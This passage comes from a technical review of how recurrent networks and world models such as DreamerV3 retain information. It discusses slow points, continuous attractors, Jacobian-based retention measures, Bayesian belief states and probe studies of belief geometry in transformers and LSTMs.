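to the present state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the input excites mode $a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which its trace then lies. A network can have very slow modes and still forget an input that excites only the fast ones.

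These time constants describe small displacements, so a short one doesn't rule out long memory. For example, a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. At 0 the derivative is 2, so the state moves away. At ±0.96 the derivative is 0.17, which gives a time constant of about half a step. Yet a unit that starts above zero stays above zero, so it could permanently store whether the ball was on the left or the right. The small derivative means that the unit quickly removes disturbances, which protects the stored sign from noise but also soon erases everything else about the starting value.

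### A line of slow points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated network and an ungated one on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in its hidden states, whereas the states of untrained networks filled many more dimensions. When the input was zero, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The search found about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, and they lay along a curve. The slowest mode at these points had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100 words. The average review was about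 175 words long. The slowest mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

This structure is an approximate line attractor. If the hidden state is pushed off the line, it quickly returns, and its position along the line hardly changes without new evidence. Similar structures appeared in the other architectures and datasets.

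The position on the line is a running total, so it doesn't record word order. A total is nearly enough to classify sentiment. On IMDB, a classifier that ignores word order reached 88.5% accuracy, more than any of the four recurrent networks (86.9% to 88.0%), though on Yelp the gated networks beat that classifier by about two percentage points. A one-dimensional memory is most likely in a task whose answer is a single number, so a world model that needs a ball's position, its colour and the layout of the room may store them quite differently.

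The figure of 1,000 words is a local estimate, not a measured memory span. The linear approximation had a relative error of about 10% after one step, and these errors accumulated until its path diverged from the real network's.

### One slow point for each memory

In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) measured how long memories last and related this to the slow points. Their networks received a sequence of noise images with one real picture among them, either a handwritten digit or a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. When a signal arrived later, the network had to classify the picture into one of ten classes. Training sequences had at most 20 steps.

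Ordinary training failed, but two kinds of curriculum worked. One gradually lengthened the delay, and the other gradually added classes. Networks from both curricula performed similarly at the trained delays. At longer delays, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and it was higher in the networks trained on gradually longer delays.

Haviv and colleagues then searched for slow points, with the input held at the average noise image. They started from the average hidden state of each class and always found a slow point that the network's readout assigned to the same class. The more slowly the state moved at this point, the more accurately the network recalled the class after 1,000 steps for digits and 500 for photographs. This held for both GRUs and LSTMs.

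To test whether slowness causes longer memory, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$
\mathcal L' = \mathcal L + \lambda_S \sum_{i} \lVert F(\bar h_i, v^*) - \bar h_i \rVert
$$

where $\bar h_i$ is either the slow point for class $i$ or simply the average state of that class. They trained with the penalty for 5,000 steps after 140,000 steps of normal training, and compared the result with networks that received the same extra training without it. They report a dramatic improvement at long delays and almost no change at the trained ones. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the penalty changed the speed directly.

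The result is relevant to world models because the penalty lengthened memory without longer backpropagation through time, which DreamerV3 limits to 64 steps. But Haviv and colleagues knew which ten things the network had to remember and could average the states for each, and nobody has such a list for everything an agent might see.

Memories also competed for slow points when classes were added. A new class usually took over a slow point that had belonged to an existing class, and accuracy on that existing class then fell more than accuracy on the others.

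### Are continuous attractors too fragile?

Ten classes need only ten slow points, but a direction or a position can take any value in a continuous range. An ideal memory for such a quantity would be a continuous attractor, an unbroken line, ring or surface of fixed points. The objection is that any change to the weights, however small, can destroy this structure. A unit with $h_t = a\,h_{t-1}$ stores any value forever if $a$ is exactly 1, but gradient descent will almost never land on that value. At 0.999 every stored value decays toward zero, and at 1.001 every value except zero grows without limit.

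Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, accept the objection but argue that it matters less than it seems. If states return to the attractor much faster than they move along it, a small enough change to the network leaves a line, ring or surface of the same shape close to the original. The state drifts slowly along this "slow manifold". In a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, for example, random changes to the weights replaced the ring of fixed points with 2 to 12 separate ones, but a ring-shaped path remained and attracted nearby states.

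The error after $t$ steps is the distance between the stored value and the original. Its average over all starting positions on the manifold is at most $t$ times the greatest drift speed. For example, if a ring that stores a direction drifts by at most 0.05° per step, the average error is at most 1° after 20 steps and 12.8° after 256.

Over much longer times, the fixed points that remain on the ring determine the error. With eight evenly spaced stable points, every stored direction ends up at one of them, up to 22.5° from where it started. Two networks can therefore perform equally well over the trained delay and very differently later.

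Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with 64, 128 or 256 units to remember a direction or to track it from the speed of turning. All the solutions they found had a slow manifold, most often a ring with alternating stable and unstable points. Slow manifolds are therefore a common solution, but not the only possible one. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states during training, which favours networks that pull disturbed states back. Their argument also requires the network's activity to correspond smoothly to the remembered value, and they note that it does not cover effectively feedforward memories, in which activity passes from one set of units to the next.

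### Training a network to be slow

In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) observed slow manifolds forming during training. They trained a network to read a stream of random numbers and output the sum of the two marked ones at the end. Accuracy stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly just after the slow points rearranged.

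A closer test used 100 networks whose recurrent weights were simple enough to reduce to a single variable. Of these, 97 learned the task, by forming a flat region in which the variable barely moved. The extent of this region correlated with test accuracy (0.87 on average). The number of exact fixed points showed no clear relationship with accuracy, and about a fifth of the successful networks had only one fixed point during and after the change. This supports the view that a memory must change slowly over the required delay but doesn't need a true continuum of fixed points. Counting exact fixed points can therefore miss a good memory.

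Haputhanthri and colleagues then added a penalty on movement:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{slow}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in M} \big(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\big)^2
$$

where $M$ is a chosen subset of the units, half of them in the main experiments. Unlike Haviv's penalty, this one doesn't require anyone to know what the network should remember. It shortened the initial phase without progress. In a task that required comparing two streams of pulses, 14 of 20 networks with very strong initial connections learned with the penalty and none of 20 learned without it.

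The penalty helped little when the initial weights were already favourable, and often slowed learning after the abrupt improvement. Haputhanthri and colleagues also expect it to hurt performance on tasks that need fast-changing activity. Their evidence for the penalty is more about how quickly networks learn than how long they remember. A state that never changes has the lowest possible penalty but stores nothing, so slowness helps only alongside a loss that rewards prediction.

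Their decoding test used a different method, which pushes each unit in the subset to copy its own previous value and ignore the other units. Decoders could recover both marked numbers throughout the trial from these units but not from the rest, so the memory ended up in the units designed to hold it. The test doesn't show that the movement penalty has the same effect.

Changing the architecture is another option. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, borrowed an operation common in the brain's cortex, in which pooled activity divides each neuron's response. Without its noise terms, their network is

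$$
\tau_R\, \dot R = -R + \frac{W_R f(R) + v}{\eta + G}, \qquad \tau_G\, \dot G = -G + W_G f(R)
$$

Here $R$ is the activity that holds the memory, $G$ is the pooled activity that inhibits it, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $\eta$ is a positive constant. The divisions and the time constants $\tau$ apply to each unit separately. When activity rises, $G$ rises too and limits it.

When trained to track direction from turning speed, about 90% of these networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs, which mostly broke the ring into separate stable points. This result is relevant to Dreamer, which uses a GRU, although Gu and colleagues did not test world models. They could not compare the designs on pure storage because their GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn that task. Haviv's networks also failed until they were trained with a curriculum, so the GRUs and LSTMs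 may have failed as much because of their training as their architecture.

Gu and colleagues call division "mathematically essential" for keeping the ring intact under changing inputs. The evidence is that the ring broke into separate points during tracking in a variant that subtracts $G$ instead of dividing by it. That variant still performed competitively, so the task did not require an unbroken ring.

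A broken ring has an advantage over long periods. Noise made the state wander along the smooth ring, while separate stable points limited the error by pulling the state back. Suppose that noise moves a stored direction by about 1° per step. On a perfectly flat ring, the typical (root-mean-square) error after $t$ steps is $\sqrt t$ degrees. With eight evenly spaced stable points, it is about 13° at any delay, provided that the noise never pushes the state from one point to the next. The flat ring is therefore more accurate only for about the first 170 steps.

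### Memories that move

Information can also last while the state keeps changing, as in the chain of units and the rotating arrow discussed earlier. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) propose that trained networks combine these two mechanisms. In their account, the hidden state contains several subspaces, each holding one remembered item. At every step, the network copies each item into the next subspace and writes a newly computed item into the last one.

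In one task used by Karuvally and colleagues, a network reads eight vectors and then repeats them over and over with no further input. The predicted solution moves the items around a loop of eight subspaces, so each returns to its original place after eight steps. The raw hidden states of a trained network showed no obvious pattern, but the individual items became visible when the researchers expressed the states in terms of these subspaces.

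They compared the eigenvalues of the trained recurrent weights with the theory on four such tasks, using 20 random seeds per setting. Where the ranks of the two matrices matched, the average error in the eigenvalues' angles was at most about 0.011 radians. In a linear network these angles determine how a pattern turns, so the match is good evidence that the theory describes that movement correctly. But the comparison ignored the eigenvalues' magnitudes, which determine how long the pattern lasts, so it isn't good evidence for how long the memory persists.

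The account is also narrow in scope. The theory is linear, the tasks used binary inputs and linear rules, and the networks received no input while they recalled the items. One setup, with exactly the 64 units that the eight vectors require, reached 97% accuracy, but its eigenvalues did not match the theory.

Karuvally and colleagues point out that standard fixed-point analysis becomes impractical when many directions don't settle down. It can also be misleading for a simple chain, whose eigenvalues are all zero. This implies a time constant of zero, yet a chain of 100 units holds each input perfectly for 100 steps. The rotation by 9 degrees per step has only one fixed point, at the origin, but its eigenvalues have magnitude 1, which correctly implies that nothing fades.

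Cross-temporal decoding can help to distinguish these mechanisms. The predictions in the table are inferences from how each mechanism works, not measured results.

| Mechanism | Decoder fitted at one delay and tested at others | What ends the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Line or ring of slow points | Works at all delays, with errors that grow as the state drifts | Drift and noise along the line |
| Separate slow points | Works at all delays once the state has settled, but only for which point it is | Escape from the slow point |
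| Chain | Works only at the delay used to fit it | The end of the chain |
| Loop of subspaces | Works again after every full cycle | Loss during copying |

The first two rows of the table look alike when the remembered quantity is a category. When it is a direction, the decoded values at long delays should cluster if the state has settled at separate points. Units whose activity steadily rises or falls complicate this test, because they can shift the output of a fixed decoder even if the hidden state still encodes the remembered value along the same axis. Haputhanthri and colleagues found more of these units after the abrupt improvement in accuracy.

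### When new input arrives at every step

Fixed-point analysis requires a constant input, which is a reasonable simplification in the experiments above. The sentiment study used an input of zero, which is almost identical to the average word. Haviv and colleagues used the average noise image and found that other constant inputs gave similar results. But a world model receives a new image code and action at every step, and a fixed point for one input generally isn't one for the next. Zero is also a poor choice of constant input for Dreamer, because a categorical code always has one active entry for each variable.

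Searching for slow points with a constant input suits the agent facing the wall, since its input hardly changes. One could fix the image code at its value for the wall and the action at "stay", then start the search from hidden states in which the ball had been on the left or on the right. If the two groups led to different slow points, the model would have a lasting memory of the ball's side. No single constant input is representative for an agent that walks through a maze.

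The alternative is to follow small changes along the path that the model actually takes. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, measure retention by how much the present state would change if an earlier state had been slightly different. By the chain rule, this is a product of one-step Jacobians:

$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s} = A_t\, A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}
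$$

For the GRU defined earlier, with update gate $u_t$ and candidate $\tilde h_t$,

$$
A_t = \mathrm{diag}(u_t) + \mathrm{diag}(1-u_t)\,\frac{\partial \tilde h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(h_{t-1} - \tilde h_t)\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}
$$

The first term is the gate's direct effect. The other two arise because the old state also influences the candidate and the gate itself. If those two are negligible, the product reduces to the product of the gates. Even then, the average gate value poorly predicts how much of a stored value survives. A gate of 0.99 for 19 steps and 0.1 for one step retains 8% of the value, whereas a constant gate with the same average would retain 33%. A single image that makes the model overwrite an entry can therefore erase a value that the model had kept for many steps.

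The other terms may not be negligible after training. Ohno and Kumagai traced how strongly each step's inputs affected the loss in an LSTM and in a simpler network with constant leakage. The effect shrank exponentially with distance into the past before training, as expected from the gates or the leakage, but no longer shrank exponentially afterward. A time constant calculated from a trained model's gates may therefore be wrong.

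For DreamerV3's 8,192 units, each $A_t$ would have 67 million entries, but one rarely needs the whole matrix. To study memory of the ball, one can take the difference $d$ between the average states for "left" and "right" just after the ball leaves view, then use automatic differentiation to compute $A_{s+1}d$, $A_{s+2}A_{s+1}d$, and so on. The length of each result shows how much a small change along $d$ has grown or shrunk. The method also works for moving codes, because it follows the change even as its direction shifts.

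In an RSSM, the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ also affects the new one indirectly, through the sampled $z_{t-1}$. Holding the recorded samples fixed isolates the direct effect. The indirect effect may be important in open loop, where the samples depend on the hidden state alone. An ordinary derivative does not describe this effect well, because a small change to $h_{t-1}$ usually leaves a categorical sample unchanged but occasionally flips it to another category.

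Even an exact Jacobian product measures sensitivity, not the amount of stored information. For the unit with the update $\tanh(2h)$, the product over twenty steps near $h = 0.96$ is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, although the unit still stores the sign perfectly. In a chaotic network, the product is large even when the original value cannot be recovered, because the network amplifies noise along with the memory. A complementary test runs the model from two real hidden states, one from a history with the ball on the left and one with it on the right, using the same later images, actions and random numbers. If the states stay further apart than two runs that differ only in their random numbers, the model has retained the difference, even if every small disturbance has died out.

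## Does the hidden state hold a belief rather than a record?

If a model runs from two histories that differ only in where the ball lay, its hidden states may gradually converge. This apparent forgetting can be correct if someone may have moved the ball in the meantime, because the difference would fade in an ideal memory too. One can judge what a hidden state should contain by comparing it with the belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world.

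### How an ideal memory fades

The Bayes filter computes the belief one step at a time. If $b_{t-1}(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at the previous step, the new belief after action $a_{t-1}$ and observation $x_t$ is

$$
b_t(s') = \frac{p(x_t \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''} p(x_t \mid s'') \sum_s p(s'' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}
$$

The sum over $s$ applies the world's transition rules to the old belief. The factor $p(x_t \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that a recurrent network's update has the same form, since its new hidden state depends only on the old hidden state, the latest action and the latest observation.

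Suppose that the ball is in room A or room B. At every step it stays where it is with probability 0.9, and a sensor names the right room with probability 0.8. The agent starts with no idea where the ball is, and the sensor reads "A" twice in a row. The probability of room A develops as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{first reading:}\quad & \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80 \\
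\text{one step of prediction:}\quad & 0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.74 \\
\text{second reading:}\quad & \frac{0.8 \times 0.74}{0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26} \approx 0.92
\end{aligned}
$$

If the sensor then fails, only the prediction step remains. It turns a probability $b$ into $0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$, so

$$
b_{t+1} - 0.5 = 0.8\,(b_t - 0.5)
$$

The world's dynamics shrink the probability's excess over 0.5 by a factor of 0.8 per step, a time constant of about 4.5 steps. From 0.92, the probability falls to 0.64 after five steps, 0.55 after ten and 0.505 after twenty. Even a network that stored both readings perfectly for all twenty steps could guess the room correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

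New evidence usually makes the effect of an earlier reading fade faster. The probability of room A is 0.80 after a first reading of "A" and 0.20 after a first reading of "B", a gap of 0.60. After three more readings of "A", the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.93, a gap of 0.03. With no further readings, the gap after three steps would be 0.31.

### What a memory may rightly discard

If the agent now looks into room A and sees the ball, its belief that the ball is there becomes 1, whatever the sensor read before. More generally, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) describes each history by a predictive vector, which fixes the probabilities of all possible futures, so histories with the same vector give the same probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that histories with nearby vectors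 must lead to similar predictions. A hidden state doesn't need to distinguish histories that lead to the same belief, so a probe may fail to recover an old sensor reading that the model has rightly discarded.

The formal term for a summary that loses nothing of use is a sufficient statistic. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state in this way: a function $b_t$ of the history such that, for every bounded function $f$ of the future,

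$$
\mathbb E\big[f(\text{future}) \mid b_t\big] = \mathbb E\big[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{history}\big]
$$

This definition is broader than the one used above, because a complete transcript of the history also satisfies it. We therefore cannot tell from good predictions alone whether a network holds a belief or a record, which differ in what information they leave out.

In practice, a belief and a record differ in degree. Twenty steps after a single reading, the probability of room A is 0.5035 if the reading was "A" and 0.4965 if it was "B". In exact arithmetic, a probe could still recover the reading from this probability, but a little noise would hide it.

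When the researcher knows the rules of the environment, as in a simulator, the filter is a fairer standard than perfect recall. The researcher can run it on the same episodes and fit the same lagged probes to its beliefs. If the probes decode old readings less accurately from the world model than from a supervised network trained to report them, but as accurately as from the filter's beliefs, the world model's forgetting may be harmless.

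Whether discarding information is harmless depends on what the state is used for. A model that has never trained on episodes in which the ball matters later may discard the ball's position without predicting any worse, then fail when a new task requires it. Kim similarly points out that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations but lack distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action.

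### Do recurrent networks learn to track beliefs?

Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in networks that learn Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. They compared five kinds of gated recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs.

In the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the junction. A stochastic version sometimes moves the agent in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape with only a noisy measure of its altitude, and in the varying version it also starts facing an unknown direction.

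To compare hidden states with beliefs, they estimated the mutual information between the two. Their estimator trains a second network $T$ to give high scores to hidden states paired with their own beliefs and low scores to mismatched pairs. For any such network,

$$
I(h; b) \ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \ln \mathbb E_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big]
$$

and training raises this lower bound as far as it can. In the hiking tasks, where the exact belief is too hard to compute, a set of sampled positions stood in for it.

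Mutual information rose during training in all these environments, and so did the reward that the agents collected:

| Environment | Linear correlation between information and reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

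These correlations are weak evidence that better beliefs caused better behaviour, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. A better policy also visits more of the maze, which makes more information available. Lambrechts and colleagues addressed this second problem by repeating the measurement on histories from other policies. The information still rose during training, even on histories from a completely random policy, so changes in the agent's behaviour cannot explain the whole increase.

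In the shorter T-Maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits of information, close to the maximum of 6.67, and none with less than 5 bits earned the full reward. The 102 possible states are 51 positions in each of two layouts, so the agent's position accounts for about 5.7 bits of the maximum and the treasure's side for only one. A high total therefore does not prove that a network remembers the side.

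The main difficulty is that the belief is a function of the history, so a complete record of the history would have just as much mutual information with the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues came closer to separating the two in another experiment, where they added variables that drift at random and don't affect the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. As GRUs trained, information about the relevant part of the belief rose and information about the irrelevant part fell, and both changes continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that kept a full record would not show this decline. However, the networks did not erase the irrelevant variables. With four of them in the T-Maze, the hidden states still held more information about those variables than about the maze, because the variables are much less predictable.

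This selectivity may not carry over to world models, which learn to predict observations as well as rewards. Each drifting variable takes a random step of variance 1, and its observation adds noise of variance 1. Once the variable has drifted for a while, predicting its next observation from the latest one alone has an error variance of 3, compared with about 2.62 for the ideal filter. A world model that reconstructs everything it observes can therefore reduce its prediction error by tracking variables that a value learner can ignore.

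Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) note in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* that forming beliefs is not the only way to behave successfully under partial observability, nor the way that scales best to complex environments.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Mutual information shows how much a network's hidden state reveals about the belief, but not how the network arranges that belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the arrangement in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A belief over three hidden states of the process generating the data consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape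 called a simplex.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, resembles the two-room example with a third room. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues later used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting letter $x$, the filter becomes

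$$
b_t = \frac{b_{t-1}\, T^{(x)}}{b_{t-1}\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1}
$$

where $b$ is a row of three probabilities and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Each letter pulls the point towards a corner, while the possible moves between states pull it back towards the centre. Repeating these updates for every possible sequence of letters produces a fractal pattern inside the triangle.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, without telling it anything about hidden states. They then recorded the residual stream, a vector of 64 activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a matrix $W$ and a constant $c$ that brought $Wa + c$ as close as possible to the true belief for each activation vector $a$. The fitted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared on the 80% of the data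 held out from the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

Experiments on Mess3 cannot show that the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the beliefs in this process are linearly equivalent to the probabilities of the next letter, so a linear probe that finds one will always find the other.

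The Random–Random–XOR process is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third, much as the ball's position doesn't help predict the next image of the wall. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The beliefs were readable only from all layers together, not from any single layer.

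A network trained only to predict the next observation may need to keep information that a later prediction depends on. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network can predict each next symbol as well as possible only if its state contains everything about the past needed to predict the entire future as well as possible. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can't look back at earlier symbols and has only its state. The theorem describes a perfect predictor, though, and DreamerV3's free-bits floor and 64-step training segments may allow its state to keep less information than the theorem requires.

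A trained transformer's attention also reflects how fast the world changes. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied Mess3 with a 0.15 probability of moving to each of the other two states. Without new letters, a belief's distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of $1 - 3 \times 0.15 = 0.55$ per step. The transformer's attention to past letters fell by the same factor with each step into the past. Attention adds up separate contributions from the letters, so the activations just after it form a different fractal from the true beliefs. The next layer brings them close to the belief geometry. A recurrent network does not need this intermediate step, because it can update its state one observation at a time, as the filter does.

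### Recurrent networks and beliefs without hidden states

Riechers and colleagues extended the test to LSTMs, GRUs and ungated recurrent networks. They also used processes that a conventional hidden-state model would need infinitely many states to generate. One of these, Bloch Walk, emits ordinary symbols from a four-letter alphabet, and a model with one qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it exactly. The belief is then a point in a disc instead of a triangle. Another process, Moon, has no finite quantum model either, but it does have a three-dimensional model in a more general mathematical theory.

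In both LSTMs and transformers, a linear map recovered the predicted shapes for all three processes. The angles between the recovered beliefs matched the theory with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for beliefs from a simpler model in which only the last three symbols matter. Untrained networks gave poor fits, so the architecture alone did not produce the geometry.

The activations in these networks are ordinary numbers, and no quantum computation takes place. A few continuous numbers can specify a point in a disc as easily as a point in a triangle. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that the match holds only up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The more useful lesson for world models is that these networks represent what matters for future observations, which need not correspond to the variables in a simulator. Prediction doesn't require distinguishing two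 simulator states that always produce the same observations, so a probe that fails to separate them has not found a defect in the network.

### What a fitted map can show

In these experiments, the researchers knew the process and could compute every belief in advance. The processes Shai and colleagues used had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Realistic worlds have far more states. Twenty balls that can each be in one of two rooms have about a million joint arrangements, so a full belief would need about a million numbers, far more than DreamerV3's 8,192 units. If the balls move independently, twenty probabilities are enough. A world model would have to learn such a compression, and the researcher would have to guess it before fitting a probe.

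The linear map is also fitted by the researcher rather than found in the network. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) therefore applies the shuffled-label test to its own belief probes. Passing that test shows that the activations carry information about the belief, but not that the network computes the belief by Bayesian updating, which Shai and colleagues say they did not test.

A high probe score doesn't prove long memory either. Balcells and colleagues gave six existing language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden-state processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Yet their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as accurately as a model that uses the last three to five symbols. Intermediate activations often supported better predictions than the final output, which may explain part of the gap.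 Another likely reason is that recent symbols largely determine the belief when old evidence fades quickly. A test for long memory needs a process in which an old observation still strongly affects the ideal belief.

### Why predicting the next code may not produce a state

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, examine models that encode an observation and learn to predict the next code. Their simplest counterexample is a point that moves around a circle. Its true state $s_t$ has two coordinates and turns by an angle $\theta$ at every step, but the observation $x_t$ shows only the first coordinate. Then

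$$
x_{t+1} = \cos\theta\; x_t - \sin\theta\; s_{t,2}
$$

where $s_{t,2}$ is the hidden second coordinate. With a quarter turn, the states $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ both give an observation of 0, but the next observation is $-1$ in one case and $1$ in the other. No function of the current observation can predict both. Wang and colleagues prove this for every angle except those at which $\sin\theta = 0$. Two successive observations remove the ambiguity, because $x_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\; x_t - x_{t-1}$.

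They confirmed this on a slightly noisy rotation of 0.4 radians per step. When predicting eight steps ahead, a network that received only the current observation had a mean squared error of 2.27, compared with 0.030 for one that received the last eight observations. At sixteen steps, the errors were 0.778 and 0.056. The first network appears to improve only because sixteen steps are about a full turn, which brings the point back near where it started. Training the second network to predict eight steps ahead instead of one only reduced its sixteen-step error from 0.056 to 0.053. The network needed the missing coordinate, not a longer prediction target. This explanation fits the velocity probes of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, which failed with one image but succeeded with three.

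The theorem is compatible with *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which proposes next-latent prediction as a way to learn belief states. The hidden state of a transformer or an RSSM can draw on the whole history, so it can contain the coordinate that a single observation lacks. But the theorem means that predicting the next code from the current one cannot replace memory.

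Even with a complete state, predicting only the average next state is not enough to predict further ahead. Suppose that $s_{t+1} = s_t^2$ plus noise of variance 1. From $s_t = 0$, the best single-step prediction is 0, and applying the rule again gives 0 for the second step. The true average at the second step is 1, because the squared noise averages 1. Wang and colleagues use this example to show that a model trained with squared error can predict the average perfectly one step ahead and still get it wrong two steps ahead. An RSSM can avoid this problem because it samples $z_t$ from a distribution.

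### What would count as a belief in an RSSM?

Kim treats the Dreamer models as the standard example of a recurrent belief state. This describes the state's role in the design, not a measurement of its contents. The posterior over $z_t$ is a distribution over learned codes, not over states of the world, and the next hidden state receives only one sample from it. Any lasting uncertainty about the ball's room therefore has to be encoded in $h_t$. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tries a Dreamer variant that carries several sampled states forward in parallel. Together, these samples can approximate a belief with several separate peaks, such as "probably room A, possibly room B, but nowhere in between".

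The two-room example suggests a direct test for an ordinary RSSM, using two pairs of histories. The first pair should lead to the same belief by different routes. One history has three readings of "A" and the other has three of "B", and both then include a clear view of the ball in room B. The second pair should end with the same reading but lead to different beliefs. For example, "A" then "A" gives a probability of 0.92 for room A, while "B" then "A" gives 0.58. After a few more steps with identical inputs, a hidden state that holds a record would differ within both pairs. One that holds a belief would differ clearly only within the second pair, and the hidden state of a model without memory would differ in neither. Gates near 1 can preserve traces of old readings whether or not they are useful, so the size of the difference in the first pair means little unless it is compared with the second.

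## What do trained world models remember of a place they have explored?

In the two-room example, even an ideal memory of the ball's location fades, because the ball may have moved. But in a maze that never changes, the ideal belief about a wall the agent has seen stays the same however much time passes, so a model that loses it has failed to remember. Researchers therefore test long memory in places where walls and objects stay put for a whole episode, and use separate tests for objects that move while out of view.

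### Maps in the state of a predictive agent

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, decoded whole maps from an agent's recurrent state. Their agent's LSTM received first-person images and actions. A second recurrent network started from the LSTM's state $h_t$, ran forward for $k$ steps on actions alone and predicted the image at the end. Training minimised

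$$
\mathcal L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \ln p\big(x_{t+k} \mid h_t,\ a_t, \dots, a_{t+k}\big)
$$

over random starting times $t$ and distances $k$. The greatest distance, which they call the overshoot length, was typically between 4 and 32 steps.

In theory, $k = 1$ is enough, by the theorem about perfect next-step predictors that Shai and colleagues cite. Gregor and colleagues argue that this fails in practice because the last few images almost determine the next one. The prediction then hardly depends on older information in the state, so the gradient for retaining that information is close to zero. An image many steps ahead may show a place that the agent left long ago, so predicting it rewards remembering the layout. Dreamer's KL terms look only one step ahead, so they should reward long memory just as weakly at most time steps.

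To test this, Gregor and colleagues built Random City, a flat plane with randomly placed coloured boxes for buildings. A scripted agent walked between random locations, and they trained separate decoders to predict its position and orientation, and a top-down map, from the model's state. When a new building came into view, it appeared on the decoded map, and buildings seen earlier stayed there after the agent had turned away. The current image no longer showed those buildings, so the state must have retained them.

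Longer overshoot, up to a certain length, improved the decoding of both position and map for every training loss that Gregor and colleagues tried. A contrastive loss, which trains the model only to distinguish the true future from other candidates, gave the best position decoding but poor map decoding. They suspect that exact location is enough to distinguish moments within an episode, and that the cities are varied enough for the network to distinguish episodes without a map. A loss that required the model to generate the image gave the best map decoding and improved most with long overshoot.

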